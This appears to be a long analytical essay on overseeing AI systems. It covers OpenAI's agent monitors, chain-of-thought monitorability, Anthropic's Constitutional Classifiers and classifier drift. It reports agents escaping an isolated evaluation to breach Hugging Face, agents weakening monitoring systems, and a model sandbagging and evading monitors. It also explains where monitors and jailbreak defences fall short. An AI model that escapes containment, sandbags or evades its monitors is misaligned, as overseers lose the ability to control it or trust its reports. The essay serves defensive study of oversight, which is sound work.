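In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left the isolated environment of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors on that evaluation, so a more accurate monitor would have made no difference. The March figure of more than 99.9% applied to internal coding traffic, which did not include the evaluation.

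A developer can include such gaps in the calculation by multiplying two shares:

overall recall = share of harmful cases that the monitor reads × recall on the cases it reads

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the version of OpenAI's monitoring in use until 21 July. According to Diario TI, they found that about 10% of the Codex coding traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. If harmful cases were spread evenly across that traffic, a monitor that caught 95% of the harmful cases it read would catch 85.5% of them overall.

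The unreviewed traffic probably wasn't spread evenly, because it came from points where an agent condensed its earlier work. This happens mainly in long sessions, which give an agent more opportunity to do harm. The reviewers also found that monitoring started only when the agent handed control back to the user, so an agent that kept working could postpone its review indefinitely. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the problems and is still working on one. The review was a pilot that did not assess the later expansion, and OpenAI could withhold confidential information.

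According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI's October system covers every training run with reinforcement learning and every evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra, and all internal Codex traffic. Someone still has to check this coverage regularly, because a monitor can't flag traffic it never receives.

The agents can also interfere with the monitoring. OpenAI's agents twice weakened monitoring systems in October while doing other work, after misreading ordinary coding instructions as permission, according to The Geek's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI дважды отключили системы контроля в октябре*, a Russian report relaying the Financial Times. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already called the worry that models could disable or evade their monitors "very valid" (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its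 most advanced AI model yet*).

### A replayed incident and a live one

To test the new system, OpenAI replayed the July agents' recorded behaviour with its current monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given responders time to interrupt the agents. Nobody outside the company has published a check of the result.

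The warning came so early that the monitors would still have been useful if they had been many hours slower. But this was an easier test than a new incident would be. OpenAI had investigated the July events in detail and might have adjusted the monitors to detect them, deliberately or not. The recorded agents also couldn't react to being monitored, as live ones might.

One successful replay is also weak evidence about the miss rate, because a monitor that catches only 5% of such incidents would still pass a single test one time in 20. The replay doesn't measure false alarms either, since a monitor that flagged every session would have given an even earlier warning.

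An alert also has to reach someone who acts on it. The July incident began in an evaluation, and under the October rules staff respond to alerts from evaluations only during working hours. Unless the system paused the work itself, an alert raised at 6 p.m. on a Friday could wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday. That is about twice the lead time in the replay.

The September incident was smaller, but it is stronger evidence because the monitors had to pick out an unfamiliar event from live traffic and a person had to respond. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days.

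This is still only one case, and it came to light because the monitors caught it. Incidents they miss may never be recorded, so the miss rate cannot be calculated from successful detections alone. An unauthorised connection is also easier to recognise than, say, a deliberately misleading research report.

OpenAI also tests its monitors on simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, but it has not published the detection rates. Monitors built on its model GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on two related models, Terra and Luna, partly because OpenAI had optimised the monitoring instructions for Sol. The results would be more convincing if OpenAI finalised the monitors beforehand, had an outside team stage incidents that the monitors' developers had never encountered, and reported both the incidents caught and the false alarms on ordinary traffic.

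### Auditing what the probes clear

The random 5% sample is a direct way to look for cases that the probes miss. If the probes miss k harmful sessions and the sampling is independent, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is

1 − 0.95^k

Each missed session therefore has a 5% chance of being in the sample, and with 45 missed sessions the chance of sampling at least one is about 90%. The reviewer model must then recognise the sampled session as harmful. If its recall on these sessions is q, the chance of finding at least one of k missed sessions is 1 − (1 − 0.05q)^k.

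| Harmful sessions the probes miss | Sample contains at least one | Reviewer finds at least one, if q = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% |
| 45 | 90% | 68% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 92% |

The audit is therefore good at finding repeated behaviour but likely to miss a single event. If a model has learned a trick that it uses in hundreds of sessions, the sample will almost certainly include some of those sessions. If a single act of sabotage gets past the probes, the audit will also miss it at least 19 times in 20.

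The company can also use the sample to estimate the total number of misses, since each sampled session represents 20. If the reviewer finds three harmful sessions in the audit and overlooks none, the best estimate is 60 missed sessions, with a 95% interval of about 12 to 175. If it finds none, there could still be almost 60 missed sessions.

A developer can improve its odds of catching a missed harmful session, without reading more traffic, by sampling cleared sessions with high probe scores more heavily. Suppose it reads 41% of the highest-scoring tenth and 1% of the rest. It still reads 5% of the total (0.1 × 41% + 0.9 × 1%), but a missed session in the top tenth now has a 41% chance of being read. This helps only if the probes tend to give harmful sessions higher scores even when they don't flag them. For completely unfamiliar misbehaviour, the scores may carry no information, and an even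 sample is then safer.

This audit measures what the probes miss but not what the reviewer model misses, and it doesn't apply to frontier training and internal Codex traffic, which skip the probes. Auditing those streams would require people, or a different kind of monitor, to examine a random sample of what the reviewer clears, because a second copy of the reviewer would share too many of its errors.

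### Measuring how much the reasoning reveals

A monitor that reads an agent's chain of thought depends on what the agent writes there. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI measures monitorability. A model is monitorable in this sense if a monitor can use the model's reasoning to predict a property of its behaviour, such as whether it cheated. This requires the reasoning to contain the relevant information and the monitor to be able to understand it.

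A monitor doesn't need the reasoning to record every step. A model that multiplies two long numbers may never write that 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the calculation. Guan and colleagues therefore measure monitorability instead of faithfulness. Faithfulness would require the text to reflect the model's computation fully, and they consider it hard or impossible to measure.

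Their evaluations come in three kinds. Intervention evaluations change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can detect that change's influence on the answer. Process evaluations test whether the monitor can tell how the model reached its answer. Outcome-property evaluations test whether it can identify a feature of the result, for instance in coding tasks that cannot be solved honestly.

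The metric is called g-mean², and in its basic form it is

g-mean² = recall × (1 − false-positive rate)

A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and a perfect monitor scores 1. The metric suits comparisons between models, but monitors with the same score can create very different workloads. A monitor with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate scores 0.81, as does one with 81% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. On 10 million harmless sessions, the first would raise a million false alarms and the second 10,000.

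Noise also affects intervention evaluations, and once produced an apparent drop in monitorability during a training run. The researchers run each problem 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it, then keep the problems where the behaviour becomes more common, but some of these increases are due to chance. If a hint has no effect and a model gets each problem wrong 30% of the time, about 44% of the problems will still show an increase, averaging about 11 percentage points. The monitor then appears to fail on these problems, although the hint had no influence for it to detect.

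This happened in a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. As training continued, the hint had less and less effect on the model, so more of its wrong answers were ordinary mistakes. To fix this, Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the runs to decide whether the hint had a real effect and the other 40% to compute the score. Under this rule, too few valid problems remained after about step 600 to report a result, and the apparent drop disappeared.

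### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it wrote there. In tests where OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could sandbag without detection and sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

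Noise of the kind Guan and colleagues found is unlikely to explain all of this, because the decline also appears in a different type of test. OpenAI gave its models more than 13,000 tasks that included instructions about how to write their reasoning. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (word fragments), Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. A model that can shape its reasoning on request may also be able to leave things out. When told that its reasoning was being monitored, Astra sometimes wrote much less of it, and some of its successful simulated attacks contained no reasoning.

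The effect on OpenAI's monitoring depends on what the monitor reads besides the reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card's comparison of a monitor that reads only the reasoning, one that reads only the actions and their results, and one that reads both, as OpenAI's production system does. The monitors that read actions were much harder for Astra to evade than the one that read only its reasoning. But the system card also reports "significantly lower full-context monitorability" than Sol's at most output lengths, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The production monitor is therefore also less effective on Astra than on Sol, even if it still catches most attempts.

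Actions reveal least about sandbagging, because a deliberate wrong answer can look exactly like an honest mistake. The system card concludes that OpenAI probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging.

More reassuringly, OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. When the model had to solve a secret mathematics problem alongside its assigned work, a monitor with the full record detected the extra work every time. But the monitor was looking specifically for irrelevant mathematics, which is much easier than finding unspecified misbehaviour. Most of the worrying results came from tests where OpenAI had instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so they measure its ability to evade monitoring rather than how often it does so unprompted.

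Lower monitorability also makes a drop in flagged misbehaviour harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI presents this as evidence of better alignment, but the count could also fall because the monitor misses more of Astra's misbehaviour. For example, if both models misbehaved in 100 sessions and the monitor's recall was 80% for Sol and 40% for Astra, it would flag 80 of Sol's sessions and only 40 of Astra's. Nothing published shows a fall in recall that large, and other tests support OpenAI's interpretation. In cybersecurity work, however, a test by the UK's AI Security Institute found worse behaviour from Astra, which completed a simulated attack outside its authorised scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. To tell whether the Codex result reflects better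 behaviour or weaker detection, OpenAI would need to plant cases of misbehaviour in Astra's own sessions and measure the monitor's recall on them.

According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as discussed in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, but monitors that also read its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

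### Which parts of the watch to delegate

Learned monitors should read the agents' sessions, because there are tens of millions of them, too many for people to read. An alert that a person confirms is useful however many cases the monitor misses. OpenAI improved its instructions to its agents in response to the March alerts, and strengthened containment in response to the September alert.

Part of this task has a well-defined target. It is usually clear whether an agent connected to a forbidden network, but often unclear whether it was deceptive or followed the spirit of a request. The narrower targets also have better evidence, in logs that the agent did not write. To detect sandbagging and hidden intentions, monitors depend heavily on the agent's chain of thought, which is becoming less informative, so visible evidence is getting harder to find. OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring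 as an alternative, but is still assessing whether its probes recognise unfamiliar misbehaviour.

This task falls furthest short on the criterion of labels and feedback. Reviewers learn almost nothing about misses from checking alerts, and there are too few severe incidents to measure recall on them. The traffic isn't stable either. Sol came out in July and Astra in September, so a miss rate measured on one model was out of date within about two months.

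OpenAI does not change the rewards of flagged samples, which avoids the most direct form of optimisation against its monitors. A developer that chooses between versions of a model by counting flags still applies a weaker form. It is also doubtful that a monitor is independent of the agent when both come from the same company and share much of their training. Network logs help with this problem more than another language model would.

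A developer therefore shouldn't treat the absence of alerts as assurance that nothing serious has happened. Isolation and limited permissions have to contain the agent even if the monitor misses everything. Where an escape could do serious damage within hours, a critical alert should automatically pause the work at any time of day, and a person should decide whether to restart it.

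## Blocking dangerous requests from people who try to get through

Some users of a public chatbot try to get past its safety classifier, and they can keep trying after each refusal. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets around a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most questions in a dangerous field. Developers worry most about this kind because making a weapon takes many steps, and an untrained person would need reliable help with nearly all of them.

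### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic's best-known defence covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how the company built it:

1. Researchers write a constitution, a policy in plain language that lists allowed and disallowed kinds of content. It allows explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals.
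2. A language model trained to be helpful, but not to refuse, writes synthetic requests and answers for every category.
3. Software varies these examples, for instance by translating them, and a model adds imitations of known attacks. Contractors supply harmless requests.
4. Anthropic trains two classifiers on the collection. One reads the user's request. The other reads the answer as the model writes it, estimates after each word fragment whether the whole answer will be harmful, and stops the answer if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

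The allowed categories are essential for limiting needless refusals. When the policy changes, Anthropic can rewrite the constitution and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

### The results of 2025

Anthropic first tested a prototype through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the faults they find. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get it to answer ten weapons questions, for rewards of up to $15,000 per report. None found a strategy that drew out answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was too strict to deploy. The highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the LLM grader, which gave credit for answers that Sharma and colleagues considered much less useful than an unguarded model's.

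A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, was far more usable. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant, and used 23.7% more compute. It reduced the success rate of synthetic jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. No single transformation of the requests got answers to all ten test questions, which Sharma and colleagues took as a sign that universal jailbreaks would fail too.

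That February, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration system with eight questions about chemical weapons. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people got past at least one question, in about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

### The 2026 successor

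*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two separate classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request, because some harmful answers look innocent on their own. This "exchange classifier" needed 50% more compute than the old pair, so the researchers put it in a cascade. In the final design, an activation probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The system then combines their scores with nearly equal weights. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar two-level cascade.

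Outside testers attacked four versions. A strategy counts as a high-risk break if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk breaks | Breaks per 1,000 attempts | Relative computing cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
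| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the saving in computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computation the guarded model already needs.

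It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from the 0.38% of 2025 to the final 0.05%. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, which Anthropic measured on its later build of the old design, the drop is about a third. Either way, the final system would refuse only about 500 of every million requests. But the refusals are not spread evenly across topics. Sharma and colleagues found the increase in refusals more noticeable on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did.

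The gain in robustness is less certain. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk break and no universal jailbreak. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 breaks on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the questions between campaigns.

A bug bounty can miss universal jailbreaks that exist, as happened with the two-stage cascade. Bounty participants found none in 569,000 attempts, but expert testers working outside the bounty found some, using substantial effort and automated tools.

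### Typical attacks and the worst attack

A fixed test set measures a classifier's average-case error. Let m(x) be 1 if the classifier misses request x and 0 if it catches it, and let q(x) be the share of the test made up of that request. Then

- average-case miss rate = Σ q(x) × m(x)
- worst-case miss rate = the largest m(x) among all the requests an attacker could write

A classifier that misses 10 of 1,000 test attacks has an average-case miss rate of 1%. Its worst-case miss rate is 100%, because an attacker who finds one of those ten can use it every time. A larger test set gives a more precise estimate of the average but cannot show that the worst case is better, since nobody can list every request a person might write.

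If a classifier misses 1% of dangerous requests, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure can be lower or higher. A hundred rewordings of one idea may all fail because the classifier detects the idea, whereas an attacker who learns from each refusal gets better at evading it.

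| 100 attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| All succeed or fail together, with a 1% chance | 1% |
| Independent, with a 1% chance each | 63% |
| The chance rises steadily from 1% to 5% | 95% |

The person who found the final system's one high-risk break reported spending 30 hours on it, but anyone who obtained the method could reuse it in minutes until Anthropic blocked it. The rate of 0.005 breaks per 1,000 attempts is therefore useful for comparing systems, but it doesn't measure an attacker's chance of success.

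### Classification as a game

Computer scientists studied this problem in spam filters long before there were chatbots. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) pointed out that nearly all data-mining methods assume the data do not depend on what the data miner does. A spammer breaks that assumption by changing messages until the filter passes them. Dalvi and colleagues modelled this as a game and derived a classifier that is optimal when the adversary responds optimally. In their spam experiments, it could greatly outperform a classifier trained in the ordinary way.

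Their adversary knew the classifier perfectly, an assumption Lowd and Meek called unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*. They studied how an attacker could learn enough about a classifier to defeat it, and found efficient ways to do this for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features. Keeping a classifier's design secret therefore gives limited protection if an attacker can keep querying it.

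*Strategic Classification* (Hardt et al., 2015) studies a related game in which people respond to a published rule. A player called Jury publishes a classifier f, and another called Contestant then changes each case x into Δ(x), at a cost c(x, Δ(x)). Contestant wants to maximise the average of f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x)). Jury wants f(Δ(x)) to match the true label h(x) as often as possible. Since Jury moves first, it should choose the rule that works best after Contestant has responded.

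Suppose a lender wants to approve applicants whose true credit score is at least 50. Applicants can inflate their score for $100 a point, and a loan is worth $2,000 to them, so they will pay for up to 20 points. If the lender publishes a cut-off of 50, everyone with a true score of 30 or more gets a loan. If it publishes 70, only those with a true score of 50 or more do. The lender now makes no mistakes, but qualified applicants with true scores below 70 have to pay to inflate them.

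A developer can likewise make its classifier stricter to allow for disguised requests. But most honest users don't disguise anything. A biology student whose harmless question is refused may give up, so the stricter rule produces false positives that the lender's rule avoided. Jury also needs to know how hard each change is for Contestant to make, and nobody knows how hard the next jailbreak will be to find.

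### When deployment changes the data

Both games are special cases of performative prediction, a framework that Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, introduced for predictions that change what they predict. Let θ stand for a classifier's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of cases it meets once someone deploys it. With ℓ(z; θ) for the loss on case z, a classifier θ_PS is performatively stable if

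θ_PS = argmin_θ E_{z ~ D(θ_PS)} [ℓ(z; θ)]

In words, no other classifier would do better on the data that this one brings about. Retraining on those data would leave it unchanged.

Suppose a classifier gives each request a suspicion score and blocks those above a threshold. Harmless requests average 20 and harmful ones average 80 before anyone adapts, and both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. The threshold that minimises the sum of the two error rates is the midpoint, 50. Attackers then tone down their requests until their scores average 60, ten points above the threshold. The developer retrains the classifier on the new traffic, and the attackers adapt again.

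| Threshold | Average harmful score after attackers adapt | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 16% | 0.1% |
| 40 | 50 | 16% | 2.3% |
| 35 | 45 | 16% | 6.7% |
| 30, where retraining settles | 40 | 16% | 16% |

With the threshold at 30, the midpoint between 20 and 40 is 30 again, so the classifier is stable. But it is much worse than the one the developer started with, because retraining has raised the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 16% without changing the miss rate. The performatively optimal threshold, which has the lowest error after attackers respond, would be 70. At that threshold, attackers would not need to tone down their requests, and the classifier would still miss 16% of harmful requests but block almost no harmless ones.

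Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal solutions lie close together under certain conditions, but one of these is a strongly convex loss, which an error rate is not. Retraining doesn't always settle either. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a condition that guarantees it for a smooth, strongly convex loss:

εβ / γ < 1

Here ε measures how far the data move when the classifier changes, β how smoothly the loss varies with the data, and γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Retraining converges if ε is small enough. That is plausible for loan applicants who adjust their scores a little, but much less so for jailbreaks, where one discovery can suddenly change which requests get through.

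The example also treats every miss as equally harmful. If attackers get less useful answers when they tone down their requests, the stricter threshold may be worth its false positives.

### Whether a classifier has to be unbeatable

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is "probably impossible". The case for using classifiers anyway is that they make jailbreaks harder, developers can update them quickly, and other safeguards can catch people who keep trying.

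There is decent evidence that evading a classifier makes the model's answers less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions while applying two attacks of the kind that had beaten the older classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. The difference worried them because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

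The time needed to find a jailbreak is less reassuring. Testers reported that four universal jailbreaks of the separate input and output classifiers took an average of 27 hours each to find. The one for the exchange classifier took 100 hours, which is still little for a determined group. The testers were skilled, though, and they got feedback through the bounty on whether their answers were good enough. Someone trying to make a weapon might learn that an answer was wrong only by following it.

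Sharma and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a many-step process in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If there are ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes that protection because a strategy that works on one step is likely to work on the others, so the steps are no longer independent.

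A cybersecurity case tests the claim about quick updates. In June 2026, days after Claude Fable 5 was released, Amazon researchers reported a way past its safeguards. The US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. By 30 June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but the classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

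The update was fast for a learned system, but the 99% figure applies to an attack Anthropic already knew about. Apollo Research's retest of auto mode was more informative because it used attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The case is also limited evidence about danger, because Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same software flaws, so the bypass had not exposed Fable 5's most dangerous abilities.

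Part of the reason was a wide safety margin. Anthropic had set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a small bypass would let through only those. This margin inconvenienced users. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the safeguards soon after release. Anthropic made such errors less disruptive by sending blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them outright. When false alarms do less harm, the formula for tolerable errors justifies a lower threshold for blocking.

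Measures against whole accounts have the least evidence behind them. Anthropic proposes investigating users who repeatedly set off the classifiers. If it suspended an account after ten flags, an attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt would have about a 10% chance of succeeding before losing the account. Using ten accounts would raise that to 63%. The rule would also eventually suspend honest users. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 20,000 harmless requests can expect ten flags, and a chemist would reach ten sooner. A limit on flags within a short period would be fairer, but patient attackers could stay below it.

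The public demonstration did not test this part of the defence. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout and did not act against repeat offenders, so the result shows only how long a fixed classifier lasted. A better test would let outside experts attack the complete system for months, with updates and account suspensions in force, and record how long each successful attack kept working.

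### What to delegate, and what else it needs

Blocking these requests has to be automatic, because no person could read each one before the chatbot replied. For chemical and biological weapons, the requests to block are also defined well enough to write down. Cybersecurity is harder because, as Anthropic notes, professionals do many of the same things as attackers, and the difference is who is doing the work and with what authorisation. A classifier that reads only the conversation can't verify either, so checks on who gets access have to supply that evidence.

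The parts of the final system make more independent errors than most learned checks do. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with those of an external classifier than the scores of two external classifiers did with each other. Combining the probe with a small external classifier also let fewer attacks through than using either alone. But they measured this on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, and an attacker who targets the combination might find requests that both miss.

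Developers can easily generate labels from a constitution, but they lack the most important ones, those for successful attacks, because people who get through have good reason to keep quiet. The main substitute is to pay people to test the system. This testing has to continue after release and include experts with automated tools, since the bounty alone missed the universal jailbreaks that such experts found. It also has to cover the software around the classifier. In the 2025 bounty, one apparent universal jailbreak came from a programming error that let text through after the classifier had flagged it.

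This task inherently fails the criteria of stability and no optimisation against the check, even if ordinary traffic doesn't change. A developer can still delegate the blocking, because a classifier that stops most attempts at a 0.05% refusal rate is worth having. But the developer should not release a model whose misuse could be catastrophic on the assumption that no one will get past the classifier. It should first estimate how much harm a universal jailbreak could do before being noticed and closed. If that harm is unacceptable, the developer should limit the dangerous abilities to users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

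## Keeping a safety classifier accurate when models and traffic change

A safety classifier can become less accurate even when nobody is trying to evade it. Users find new uses for a chatbot, the developer rewrites its policy, or a new model replaces the one the classifier monitored. These changes would happen whatever the classifier did, unlike those studied in performative prediction, which the classifier itself causes. A developer can therefore hope to catch up with them, but noticing them in time is difficult because a classifier that has lost accuracy still returns a verdict on every request.

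### Three kinds of shift

Let x be a request and y its correct label, harmful or harmless. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, name three kinds of distribution shift:

- In covariate shift, the inputs change but each input keeps its correct label, so P(x) changes and P(y | x) does not. For example, programmers start pasting whole code repositories into a chatbot whose classifier learned from short questions.
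- In label shift, the base rate changes, while harmful and harmless requests each look the same as before. P(y) changes and P(x | y) does not. After a bombing, for instance, more people may ask how to build the same device.
- In concept drift, the meaning of "harmful" changes, so P(y | x) changes. Commenters may adopt an innocent word as code for an ethnic group, or the developer may forbid a kind of help that it used to allow.

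Each kind of change calls for a different response. Label shift changes precision but not recall or the false-positive rate, so the developer may need a new threshold or a second check, and retraining on the same kinds of examples would not help much. Covariate shift is a problem only if the classifier misclassifies the new inputs. Concept drift makes some of the old labels incorrect, so retraining on them would teach the classifier the old policy.

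A harmful shift can also be small. Xin and colleagues point out that a slight rise in abuse aimed at one group may barely change the overall distribution of words, so a monitor that compares all new text with all old text can miss it.

### A bound on the error after a shift

How much worse can a classifier get? Shai Ben-David and colleagues gave the standard answer in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). Let S be the distribution on which the developer tested classifier h, and T the one it meets now. With ε for the error rate on each,

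ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The classifier's error rate on the new inputs is at most its error rate on the old inputs, plus a measure of how much the inputs have changed, plus the combined error that the best single classifier would make on both distributions.

To compute the middle term, take any two classifiers of the same type as h and measure how often they disagree on the old inputs and on the new ones. The largest change in that rate, over all possible pairs, is ½ d(S, T). Estimating it takes only unlabelled inputs. The last term is

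λ = min over h′ of [ε_S(h′) + ε_T(h′)]

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves this minimum. On the new inputs, h can be wrong only where it disagrees with h* or where h* is wrong. They disagree at most ½ d(S, T) more often on the new inputs than on the old ones, and on the old ones they disagree only where at least one is wrong. Combining these facts gives the bound.

If the old error rate is 3%, the middle term 4% and λ 1%, the new error rate is at most 8%. But λ includes errors on the new distribution, which nobody can count without the new labels. Suppose a policy change reverses the correct label on 20% of requests, but the requests themselves stay the same. Every possible classifier is then wrong on each of that 20% under either the old policy or the new one, so λ is at least 20%. The existing classifier's error rate rises from 3% to between 17% and 23%. Because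 the requests are the same, the middle term is zero and no analysis of unlabelled traffic could have revealed the change.

The bound also concerns overall error, which, like overall accuracy, is a poor measure when harm is rare.

### Replacing the watched model

An activation probe faces an additional kind of shift, because a new version of the watched model produces different internal numbers for the same text. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated this shift in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They used a Qwen language model to compute embeddings of 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic. Each embedding represents a comment as a vector of the model's activations at the comment's last word fragment, scaled to length 1. They trained a linear classifier on 7,000 of the embeddings, then left it unchanged and added increasing amounts of random noise to the 2,000 test embeddings to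 stand in for model updates.

Sahoo and colleagues measured the classifier by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and the classifier started at 0.85 to 0.90. Noise with a standard deviation below 0.01 lowered the AUC by less than 5%, but above about 0.02 the classifier did no better than chance. They describe this as a collapse at 1 to 2% drift.

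The classifier's accuracy fell to 52%, but its average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, so a developer who tracked average confidence would have had little warning. The classifier was more than 80% confident in 72% of its wrong verdicts. A linear classifier's confidence depends on how far a score is from the threshold, and the noise pushed many scores across the threshold and well past it.

The figure of 1 to 2% understates the drift. The noise applies to each of the embedding's 896 numbers, so a standard deviation of 0.02 adds up to a vector about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6 long. That turns an embedding of length 1 by about 31 degrees, whereas the paper gives about 1 degree. Sahoo and colleagues also report a similar collapse when they added one fixed vector to every embedding, which is hard to explain because this should change all the classifier's scores by nearly the same amount and leave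 their ranking, and so the AUC, almost intact.

They also found the classifier somewhat more fragile on an instruction-tuned model than on a base model, but the instruction-tuned model was several times larger, so its size could be the reason.

Sahoo and colleagues did not update a real model in the study, and they list the size of real drift as an open question. Their advice to retrain with every update is therefore a precaution. Retraining is clearly needed when the model is replaced completely, because a newly trained model arranges its internal numbers differently and may not have the same number of them. After light fine-tuning, an old probe might still work, and the developer can easily check by running an old labelled test set through the updated model.

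### Inputs much longer than the training examples

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tested a shift in traffic instead. Its probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of them on short inputs, where the attacks had fewer than 10,000 word fragments. They then tested the probes on inputs that included whole code repositories, where the harmless examples averaged more than 900,000 fragments. In the long attacks, a harmful request came before, between or after the repositories.

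| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over the input | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring fragments | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
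| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The linear probe failed because it averages a score over every fragment of the input. If 100 fragments of a harmful request score 1 and everything else scores 0, the average is 0.5 in an input of 200 fragments but about 0.0001 in one of 900,000. An attention probe learns to give some fragments more weight, but with enough harmless code around the request, the many small weights on that code still add up to far more than the weight on the request.

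Taking the highest score removes the dilution, since adding harmless text can't lower a maximum. But a longer input has more places where a high score can occur by chance, so this probe flagged far more harmless repositories. For further experiments, DeepMind selected a compromise that computes a weighted average within every window of ten neighbouring fragments and uses the highest average.

Training on long inputs worked about as well as the better design but cost 22 times as much. The better design helped only because the researchers knew which shift to expect. The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, even though its training data included such conversations. Language models can also become less accurate on long inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model prompted to do the same job, missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones.

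DeepMind's results informed the probes it now runs on Gemini. The study's long inputs were synthetic, so the exact rates may differ on real inputs. But the first two probes failed by far too wide a margin for that to matter, and a test set of short inputs would not have revealed the failure.

### Detecting a shift from the classifier's scores

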